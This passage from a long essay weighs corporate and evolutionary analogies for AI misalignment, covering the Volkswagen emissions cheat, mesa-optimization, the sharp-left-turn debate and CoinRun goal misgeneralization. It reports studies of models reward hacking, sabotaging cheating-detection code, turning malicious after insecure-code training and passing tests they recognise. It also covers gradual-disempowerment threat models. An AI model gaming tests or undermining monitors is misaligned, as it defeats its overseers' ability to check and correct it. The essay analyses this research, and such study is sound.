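Stuart Russell uses companies only as evidence that misaligned optimizers exist. He told John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in a column the NZ Herald republished, that shareholder capitalism is a good example of a system with a bad objective, because society has told corporations to maximize returns to shareholders without accounting for other things people want, such as a healthy environment. He described the fossil fuel industry as a machine with human components that "has outwitted the rest of the human race". In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell credits a similar comparison to the inventor Danny Hillis and calls it additional evidence that misspecified objectives matter.

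"Outwitted" goes too far, because billions of people buy the industry's products and are glad to have them. Part of the harm comes from customers who also leave the climate out of their calculations. Russell's point about the objective still holds, though, and it suggests a remedy. Suppose a power plant earns its owners $10 million a year and does $15 million of damage to people who neither own it nor use its electricity. If the owners consider only profit, they will keep it running. A pollution tax equal to the damage adds the omitted value to their objective. It turns the profit into a loss of $5 million, so the owners clean up the plant or close it. But if they can hide two-thirds of the pollution, they pay only $5 million in tax, keep $5 million in profit, and leave the plant running as before.

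Volkswagen did something very like this. It wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which had tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers realized in about 2006 that they could not design an engine that both met the new standard and attracted enough buyers. So they used software that recognized the official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

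Volkswagen's objective was profit from selling cars. That objective left out the health of everyone who breathed the exhaust, most of whom had never bought a Volkswagen. Steven Barrett of MIT and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from the American cars would cause about 60 early deaths. Regulators had tried to protect people's health by making a laboratory test a condition of sale. The test was a proxy for clean exhaust and was much easier to run than measurements on the road. Engineers found a way to pass it without cleaning the exhaust, which researchers would call reward hacking if a machine had done it.

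The company also resisted correction. After independent road tests exposed the discrepancy in 2014, employees hid its cause from regulators for more than a year. They used a recall, presented as an improvement to the cars, to install software that was better at recognizing the test. The cover-up ended in August 2015, when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told California's regulators the truth. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

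The Volkswagen case is hard to dispute as proof that an organization can pursue a score at the expense of the people the score was supposed to protect, even if nobody in it wants anyone to fall ill. It is weaker evidence about machines. "Volkswagen resisted" is shorthand for decisions by particular engineers and managers, who knew they were breaking the law and had salaries and careers to protect. American courts sent two of them to prison. The case doesn't show that a badly chosen objective would lead to the same concealment in a system without a career to protect.

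Companies also offer a rough parallel to inner misalignment, though the essayists rarely mention it. Shareholders may want long-term profit while the managers they hire pursue bonuses, prestige or a quiet life. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2023 that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". But Russell points out that an employee already has her own interests, so her employer has to give her reasons to serve someone else's, whereas a robot has no interests until its designers give it some. The parallel therefore shows that an agent's goals can differ from its employer's, but it doesn't explain how training might produce the wrong goal.

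### Why a company is not a superintelligence

In the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip maximizer to academic readers, Nick Bostrom had argued that neither a corporation nor the scientific community is integrated enough to count as an "intellect". Both can do things that no individual can, he wrote, but in many fields they do much worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

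AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, adds distinctions from Bostrom's later book to the argument. Companies are good at work that managers can split into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. They gain little on work that is hard to split. A company can't write an operating system in a minute by hiring more programmers, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

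An optimizer can do a great deal of harm without being a superintelligence, so the definition matters less for the comparison than whether companies are subject to checks that a capable AI might escape. Companies are subject to at least four such checks.

Companies are made of people who can refuse an order or report it, and the Volkswagen cover-up ended because one of them did. This check is unreliable, since many people must have known about the software and it still stayed secret for years. But employees have families who breathe the polluted air, so managers can never be sure that everyone will cooperate. The parts of an AI system have no such personal stake in the harm it causes.

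Companies also act at human speed. Volkswagen's staff took years to design, refine and defend the cheat, and in that time outsiders measured the exhaust, published the results and asked awkward questions. Stross complained that even this is too fast for governments. He cited the European rule on cookie notices, which would have been a good idea in 1993 but appeared in 2011. He also quoted Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, who said in 1995 that the web went through five years of change in every calendar year. At that rate the rule was 90 years late. If regulators are that far behind companies, they would be much further behind software that acts in seconds.

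Unlike the paperclip maximizer, which nobody manages to regulate in any version of the story, a corporation is subject to the law. A court can fine it, break it up or jail its managers, and it can't easily hide from the court while it has offices, bank accounts and a registered address. Stross doubted that this works well, because regulators often come from the industries they regulate. His example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, who was then running the agency that oversees telephone companies. But Stross also observed that cars now have seat belts and crumple zones because governments insisted on them.

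Finally, a company cannot copy itself. To double its engineering staff, it has to hire and train as many engineers as it already has, and the new ones may disagree with the old. Bostrom noted in 2003 that an artificial mind is software, so a second copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it.

A commenter on MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* objected more generally that companies have to adapt to what customers, competitors and governments do, whereas the paperclip maximizer's goal has no connection to any outside feedback. This is mostly right about goals but less so about tactics, since a capable maximizer would pay close attention to feedback and use it to get more paperclips, as the player does in *Universal Paperclips*.

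These differences have led people to opposite conclusions. A reader on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the criticism that an argument for AI risk "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations". This implies that the argument proves too much, because companies have existed for centuries and people are still here. Someone worried about AI can answer that people are still here because of the four checks, and that companies do serious damage even with those checks. That answer is good if future AI systems will lack the checks, but the comparison can't establish whether they will. That depends on how people build the systems and where they let them run.

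### Regulating companies instead

Chiang found it ironic that people wanted to give superintelligent AIs ethical goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He suspected that designing a friendly AI is more fun to think about than industrial regulation, just as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than dealing with global warming. He worried about the power of a few technology companies. One of his examples was Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

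He had a point about attention, at least in 2017, when those companies were already powerful and superintelligence was hypothetical. But the failure he described is a poor reason to relax about AI. If people have not managed to align institutions that they staff, own and can sue, they have less reason to expect success with machines. The two worries also overlap, because companies build the most capable AI systems. A law that makes them test those systems both regulates an industry and addresses the AI risk.

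Chiang gave one direct argument against the risk. He wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems nobody else can understand. But Minsky's example of a dangerous machine was also a mathematician, one working on the Riemann hypothesis. Several commenters on Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang made the same objection, and one wrote that a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would still have a use for the atoms in his body.

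Chiang also wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own interests or anyone else's. This is the old objection that such an intelligent machine would know better, and it holds only if the machine has interests that strawberry fields don't serve.

### Is the fear a projection?

Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on Slate Star Codex. He began by agreeing with much of the comparison, writing that companies, evolution and future superintelligences are all "non-human optimizers" and so will naturally resemble each other. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, in that its employees know it, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This is one of the better illustrations of how a machine could understand what people want without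 having any motive to provide it.

He objected to using the resemblance between corporations and misaligned AI as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but no one concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. Corporations and misaligned AI would likewise share a mechanism, so the resemblance should, if anything, make AI risk more believable.

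Most of the reply is about projection, which means attributing one's own faults to someone else. Chiang had written that billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves, and that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Alexander, a psychiatrist, said he is very reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients. He described people who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. To show how easy such explanations are to invent, he gave one for why physicists like Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them, which was that Einstein was himself a star who drew resources away from other departments.

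Some of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's purpose. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only as a way into the subject. That fairly describes most of the essay, but Chiang also judged the fear by its origin. He wrote that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine, that this doesn't mean they reflect a real threat, and that they reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

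The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. But the origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give to the fact that someone holds it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligent AI is a serious threat, and then hears several technology billionaires warn about it. If she believes they would be twice as likely to give the warning if the threat were real (80% against 40%), her estimate should rise to about 18%. If Chiang then persuades her that men like these would be equally frightened either way, she should return to 10% but go no lower, because the warning is no longer evidence for or against the threat.

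Showing that the billionaires are projecting would therefore discredit only their testimony. It would not affect arguments that don't rely on testimony, such as Bostrom's deduction that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. Alexander added that the charge of projection was aimed at the wrong people. He said the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before the billionaires did. He is right at least about where the paperclip story came from.

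Alexander's reply is also incomplete. One commenter pointed out that he had shown that Chiang's reasoning was bad without giving any reason to think AI is dangerous. Alexander answered that he would respond to a direct argument when Chiang made one, and pointed to an introduction he had written elsewhere. Neither essay explains why anyone expects a machine to behave like the strawberry picker.

Chiang considered and rejected the idea that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained most, was complacent about AI. By 2026, after AI companies began calling for a coordinated slowdown, some commentators made the cruder accusation that the fear was a plot to raise share prices or get governments to ban smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied by citing a 2024 survey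 of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also wrote that the company leaders had been giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is the right kind of reply to an attack on motives because it uses testimony from people without the suspected motive, though it doesn't establish whether the researchers are correct.

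### How the comparison changed sides

People who worry about AI were using the comparison before Chiang turned it against them. In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander discussed proposals to automate corporations themselves as well as workers. He imagined an economy like a strategy game, in which players mine resources to build weapons, use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources, and so on forever. He admitted he had probably gone too far.

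*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful argument from the same starting point. It holds that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly aligned with human interests only because they need people to work, buy, vote and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose their main reason to look after anyone. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, would depend less on its citizens than one that taxes their wages. Companies and governments that prefer to keep people in these roles will lose out to those that don't. None of this requires an AI to seize power or even want it.

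Skeptics say that companies differ from a dangerous AI because people staff them, slow them down and sometimes leak their secrets. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI is about to remove those people. Their argument is vulnerable elsewhere, in its claim that voters and governments won't notice and stop the process. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Stross had said much the same about car makers, but he also described how governments made cars safer.

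*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) offers some experimental evidence. The experiment gave language models the job of handling a company's documents one at a time, in place of a human employee who might have raised the alarm. A single sentence naming profitability as the primary objective made the models more likely to dismiss a borderline sign of a safety problem, although it didn't tell them to discount risk. Even mild phrases such as "sound business judgment" had some effect. The effect was confined to borderline cases, and a real company would have more than one document to go on. One could also object that the models were just following instructions. The paper answers that companies will give AI systems such objectives without intending or endorsing this result, as in stories where a wish is granted and brings something the wisher didn't want.

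Chiang saw the corporation as a model for the runaway machine, but legal scholarship has treated it as a way to restrain one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes putting AI agents inside legal companies so that courts can confiscate a misaligned agent's assets or dissolve its company. This works only if the AI keeps its assets where a court can reach them. One objection is that the proposal would give resources to an AI that was behaving well only until it became powerful. The paper replies that such an AI would look for resources anyway, in less visible ways.

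Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* uses the comparison to welcome intelligent machines. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also "a great force for good in the world", and expects machines to resemble them. On the left, Nick Couldry's Jacobin essay *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) keeps Chiang's emphasis on capitalism, but responds to AI companies' own statements that their models are running out of control. Couldry treats these statements as a sign of a problem the industry finds harder to admit, a predatory form of computing power driven only by profit.

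In early 2026, the writer Nicholas Carr went further and cast AI as the paperclip, with people as the maximizer. His essay "Is AI the Paperclip?", quoted by Nielsen (2026) in a work of the same name, argues that Bostrom's story is more compelling as a fable than as a thought experiment. "It's about people making AIs," Carr writes, and he asks whether we are not "madly harvesting the world's resources" to do it. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) gives an example of how large these projects are. It describes an image of Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan and covering much of the island. MacKenzie, a sociologist, assumed that a critic had made the image to show how excessive the project was, until he found that Zuckerberg had posted it himself.

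Carr's fable describes well a race in which each company builds because the others are building. But it leaves out what made Bostrom's example disturbing, a single agent that will never lose interest in its goal. Investors can lose interest in data centers, and local councils can refuse to approve them. The fable also has no bearing on what the finished machines will do. If companies are building as single-mindedly as Carr thinks, that is another reason to worry about how carefully they are choosing the machines' goals.

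Paperclip is a program for running companies with AI staff. Its code repository dates from 2 March 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Its website advertises "orchestration for zero-human companies" and doesn't mention the paperclip maximizer thought experiment. A user enters a goal, such as building the leading AI note-taking app and bringing in a million dollars a month, and then hires AI agents as chief executive, engineers and marketers. The program links every task to the company's mission, a feature the site calls "goal alignment".

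The user acts as the board of directors, who can approve hires, change the strategy, and pause or dismiss any agent. Each agent has a monthly budget, with a warning at 80%, and stops automatically when the budget runs out. LeCun would presumably approve, since he expected designers to add ordinary safeguards like these. But they are incomplete in the way Russell feared, because they cover what agents do within Paperclip and what they spend, while users must secure the agents themselves. The program also weakens several of the checks on ordinary companies. No employee can leak anything to a regulator, work continues around the clock, and one installation can run fifty companies. According to the site, users will soon be able to download a complete business, including its staff, and start it in seconds.

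## Evolution and contraception, 2007 to 2026

The evolution story is about how agents come to have goals. The corporation story can't explain how training might give an agent the wrong goal, because employees already have their own interests when they join a company.

Natural selection favors genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, in which a woman's own child counts for a half and her sister's child for a quarter. If she gives up having one child and this helps her sister raise three more, she loses 0.5 and gains 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so a gene that inclined women to do this would tend to spread.

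Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes an ancestor who eats sugary food in the fall, stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has offspring in summer. She doesn't need to foresee any of this to eat an apple, because it tastes good. Selection favored brains that enjoyed sweet food, sex and status, since in those surroundings the enjoyment tended to lead to descendants. The surroundings have since changed, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. People have also discovered natural selection, but hardly anyone who understands it has decided to make reproductive fitness their goal.

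| In the evolution story | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process, which adjusts a network to raise its score |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective |
| Ancestral surroundings | The situations the system meets in training |
| A human being | The trained system |
| Desires for sex, sugar and status | Whatever goals the system has acquired |
| A world with cheap sugar and contraception | New situations after training |
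| Sex without children | Skilled pursuit of a goal that no longer raises the score |

The genome has no row of its own, and much of the later dispute is about where it belongs.

The evolution story illustrates the claim that training a system on a goal need not give it that goal. The story has no badly worded wish, and the objective stayed the same throughout, but humans still ended up with other goals. Among the other stories, only the paperclip maximizer illustrates this claim, and only in the version that Yudkowsky later said he had always meant.

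### From taste buds to neural networks

Evolutionary psychologists discussed contraception before anyone used it as an analogy for AI, because critics asked why evolution would lead people to have fewer children than they could. The journalist Robert Wright answered in *The Moral Animal*, quoted by Econlib (2010), that selection got people to reproduce by making them love sex and then love the babies that arrived nine months later, and that this design faltered only when contraceptive technology appeared.

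Yudkowsky drew on the same field in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which he posted on 11 November 2007 and named after a phrase by the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. He wrote that a toaster will not redesign itself when someone tries to cram in a whole loaf, because the designer's purpose is not inside the toaster. Similarly, a taste bud detects sugar whether or not sugar still helps anyone have children.

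Both essays are about people, and neither discusses how to train an AI. *Thou Art Godshatter* suggests that the problem was specific to evolution. A human engineer, Yudkowsky wrote, would have stated the goal explicitly and avoided "the obvious failure mode where it invents condoms". That was reasonable to expect of engineers who wrote an AI's goals by hand. Engineers who train neural networks don't write goals into the network, so their position is closer to evolution's than he supposed in that passage.

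In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trace public use of the comparison with evolution for this worry to at least 2016. They also credit Singh and colleagues, who drew on evolution in 2010 to explain why an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true objective by pursuing a simpler proxy that usually goes along with it.

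Hubinger and colleagues introduced technical terms for the comparison in 2019. They called evolution a "base optimizer" and the human brain a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". Most organisms, such as plants, carry out rules that selection kept, whereas a brain searches for ways to achieve its goals. Scott Alexander gave an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, where he wrote that evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

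In the paper's notation, training chooses the network settings θ that maximize O_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the behavior those settings produce. If the network is itself an optimizer, π_θ is the behavior that scores highest on its own objective, O_mesa. Training scores only the behavior, so it can't distinguish between two versions of O_mesa that produce the same behavior. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values lamplight and an agent that values pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can, so they will get the same score.

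Hubinger and colleagues also explained why the unintended goal might be easier to learn. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid it without that calculation. But their explanation depends partly on a feature of evolution that machine learning may lack. Everything evolution built into the brain had to be encoded in DNA, and early humans could not learn from their senses that genes existed, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what its makers want.

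In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, based a forecast on the comparison with evolution. He expected AI systems to take a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend far beyond anything in their training while their good behavior does not. Humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering, but they kept their old desires and invented condoms, which let them satisfy those desires without reproducing. Soares argued that many kinds of training push a system toward accurate thinking because it helps with almost any goal. He saw no comparable force pushing a system toward the goals its makers prefer.

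He gave little weight to signs that current systems behave well. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but this doesn't mean that a cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing to eat purely for the sake of fitness instead of out of hunger. He admitted that his view had an "inconvenient property", since people who doubted it would probably keep doubting until it was too late. Very little evidence could therefore test the forecast in advance, so the argument depends heavily on the one example.

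Yudkowsky and Soares took the comparison to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports one of the book's examples, that people crave ice cream and Doritos even though evolution favors organisms that survive and reproduce. Transformer's *Book Review* mentions another, that someone who designed natural selection would neither have intended nor expected people to invent calorie-free sweeteners.

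The sweetener is a better example than ice cream because it provides the taste without the energy, just as contraception allows sex without producing a child. Ice cream is richer in sugar and fat than anything our ancestors ate, so a person who overeats it gets too much of something that used to be scarce and useful.

The book's online supplement makes the same point without using evolution, in a passage quoted by Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI. An AI trained to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. Any mix of these would have got the barn painted, and a much smarter version of the AI might pursue any of them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

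### Does natural selection resemble training?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, denies that human evolution provides any evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) begins with how natural selection differs from AI training. Selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that learns for a lifetime. What the brain learned is lost at death, and selection makes another small change to the genome. Training adjusts a neural network directly, and people keep using the network that did the learning.

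Pope uses this difference to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while selection makes one. If culture preserves 1/10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, the jump came when people found a way to pass on what they had learned, without brains having to become much better at learning. AI developers already keep what their networks learn, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate.

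Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system entering new surroundings. Modern people's brains learned from modern experiences, not Stone Age ones, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same learning system. He compares people who draw lessons for AI from evolution to car makers who study the exploding cars of a firm run by "insane space clowns". The firm used land mines as hubcaps, so other car makers can avoid the explosions by not using land mines.

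Pope is more persuasive about the speed of progress than about goals. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who took it had grown up without it. They used a new technology to satisfy desires they already had without becoming pregnant. This is close to the story's case of a system that finishes learning before its world changes, though not a perfect example, because the women were still learning as adults.

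Quintin Pope concluded that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI development, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because their exact mechanisms seldom recur.

Pope and Mowshowitz disagree about whether human evolution is relevant evidence about AI training, and invented numbers can show why that matters. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: that training produces unintended goals 95% of the time, and that it does so 10% of the time. If human evolution is a fair sample of training, the human case raises the probability of the first view from 50% to about 90%. If there is only a 1 in 5 chance that it is a fair sample, and evolution was otherwise certain to produce the mismatch for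 reasons that don't apply to training, the probability rises only to about 55%. A single case can therefore be strong evidence if it is relevant, despite the common objection that one case is weak evidence.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that it is technically incorrect shorthand to say evolution optimized humans for fitness. He thinks evolution suggests, if anything, that alignment carries over robustly to new situations. A reply on LessWrong agrees that the shorthand is sloppy and accepts most of his biology, but still defends natural selection as a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. The reply seems right, because the table above requires only a process that kept some creatures and discarded others according to their results.

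### A designer who can check

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the 2025 book and put the chance that a misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%, which he considered alarmingly high. He listed five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and Harms replied to all five.

The most important difference is that developers can prepare a system for unfamiliar situations, whereas nothing in evolution aimed to stop people from using birth control. Harms agreed that this gives some hope. But he wrote that selection failed because our ancestors' environment contained no condoms, and that developers would have to prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented yet. For example, he imagined a digital copy of a person who alters his own mind until he wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's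 training bears on how to treat such a being.

Bentham's Bulldog also asked which parts of an AI's behavior correspond to liking sex. Harms answered with a list that included being polite, solving mathematical problems, ending replies with a question and telling people what they want to hear. Each tends to go along with good results in training but would be bad for a powerful system to value for its own sake. This list is probably the most useful part of the exchange, because it fills in the row of the table that people find hardest to picture.

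The remaining differences between evolution and AI training are less convincing. Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that evolution can't carry out a plan, and Harms replied that a training algorithm can't either, although the people who run it can. Harms also answered the objection that evolution never selected for organisms that believed in fitness, saying that training also rewards behavior regardless of beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog added that AI systems behave well in training more reliably than animals maximize fitness. Harms thought this comparison was unfair because animals live in a much messier world. He said the real question is whether a high score in training is what people want.

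Both sides agree that having a designer who can check, anticipate and adapt is an advantage. Soares conceded in 2022 that human trainers have a better chance than natural selection did. In Lawfare, Kraus added that engineers can pause training and try clever test cases, and that they work for companies that need useful products and have to obey laws. Harms doubts that the companies are using this advantage with enough care.

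*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than like animal breeding, which involves a designer. Breeding has worked well in some respects, since dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are. However, a breeder can judge a dog's temperament partly because the dog doesn't know it is being judged. An AI that recognizes a test could pass it for reasons other than having the disposition the test is meant to measure.

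Steven Byrnes reviewed the whole argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and thinks the two sides are partly imagining different systems. People who expect good behavior to carry over tend to assume close human supervision, while people who expect it to fail tend to assume an AI that works and learns largely on its own. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic.

### Eight billion people

In 2023 Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the story is factually wrong, because evolution succeeded brilliantly if success is measured by the number of copies of human genes. Kraus puts the human population in 2025 at 8.3 billion, far more than that of any other ape. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* presents this view and Soares's opposing view as a dialogue.

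Cannell looks at how many descendants humans have had, while Soares looks at what humans are trying to do. A man whose goal was genetic fitness would donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, and very few men do. A goal can diverge from an objective long before the results get worse. The household robot that ignored the cat, for example, did its owner a lot of good at first.

Birth rates show some of this separation. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put global fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from around 5 in the 1960s. In more than half of all countries, fertility was below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. The UN expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly.

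These figures show that people who could afford to raise more children than their ancestors are choosing to have fewer. They don't show that contraception is the cause, since child survival, schooling, housing costs and the pursuit of status may all contribute. A lower birth rate also doesn't always mean lower fitness, because more of the children may survive. A woman who bore five children in a society where half died young raised 2.5 on average, while a woman who bears 2.25 children with a 96% survival rate raises about 2.2.

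The figures also can't show that evolution has failed permanently. Selection continues, and if a strong wish for children runs in families, it may become more common. This is little comfort about AI, because such a correction can take thousands of years, and the people who trained a badly behaved system might not survive long enough for it to be corrected.

A related objection is that people do want children, at least in part. Parents make great sacrifices for them, and some people go through years of fertility treatment. In his version of the story, Wright also wrote that evolution made us love babies once they arrive. Evolution therefore gave people a goal that overlaps with fitness but isn't the same. An AI whose goals overlapped with human welfare to that extent might treat some people very well but want only a few people to exist, just as many couples want only two children.

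### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can test the underlying claim without settling any of this, and Langosco and colleagues published the best-known test. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

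The agent's success rate makes it look better at pursuing the coin than it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

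Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. Going right and going to the end wall produce the same behavior in an ordinary level, so they built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just beside the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The system had learned two wrong goals, because the part that chose actions had learned to go right and the part that estimated reward had learned to value reaching the wall.

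To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for a target, or it was following fixed rules with no target. In a simple grid, an agent that went to the target's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

Another of their experiments resembles the human taste for sugar more closely, because an agent learned to pursue keys as a goal when they were useful only for opening chests. The agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory display.

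These agents did not learn anything further after the researchers changed the levels, so Pope's objection about separate training runs doesn't apply to them. But the experiments also support those who trust in better training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both changes are easy to make, but someone has to think of moving the coin.

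Langosco and colleagues were careful to say that they had not demonstrated a mesa-optimizer.

Language models have since provided richer cases. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something from the code about what sort of character would write it. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

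An August 2025 LessWrong post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, comes even closer to the evolution story. The researchers encouraged a model to cheat on tasks and discarded every answer in which it cheated. They then removed the encouragement and trained the model on the honest answers. The model cheated more afterward. Its written reasoning in the honest answers had still discussed cheating, and training reinforced that reasoning along with the answers.

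Anthropic researchers reported a more worrying case that November. They gave a model information about how to cheat on real programming tasks from the company's own training, then let it learn to do so. Although cheating on tests was the worst behavior the tasks rewarded, in 12% of trials the model also tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

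The researchers chose unusual data or prompts in each of these studies, so the results don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. But they show that a model can learn more from an example than the behavior its trainers meant to reward.

### How reviewers took the comparison

Kraus wrote that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "leans heavily" on natural selection, but several prominent reviewers didn't discuss it. Those who did disagreed about how much it shows. Transformer's reviewer called the evolutionary analogies "elegant" and accepted that they give a reason to expect strange preferences in advanced AI, but did not see why such preferences would lead to extermination, and asked why humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. The question was still a good one, because the contraception story doesn't explain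 why an AI with strange goals would harm anyone, and the book needs instrumental convergence to explain that.

In *More Was Possible* (Asterisk, 2025), Collier objected to the book's account of training but did not mention evolution. She argued that today's models learn from human writing and that their misbehavior so far has not been alien. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people talking. She also noted that Yudkowsky expected AI to have strange values in 2006, when he thought engineers would design it by hand, and now expects the same because engineers grow it by training.

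In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* responds to the point about human writing. It argues that a system can imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. That is true of prediction, but companies also train models to act as helpful characters. Betley's experiment suggests that models do pick up something like a character from their training, which could turn out well or badly depending on the character.

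The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, doesn't discuss evolution either. The reviewer pointed out that training does produce some reliable behavior, since an AI will always answer "four" when someone asks it to add two and two. She was unsure both before and after reading the book whether people could shape an AI's wants.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputed the idea that something grown rather than designed must be dangerous. The reviewer wrote that markets also grow without a designer and have brought prosperity. The review also claimed that language models only predict text, and that programmers build the goal-setting parts of AI agents by traditional methods. This account was already out of date when the review appeared, because companies were training the models themselves to plan and use tools.

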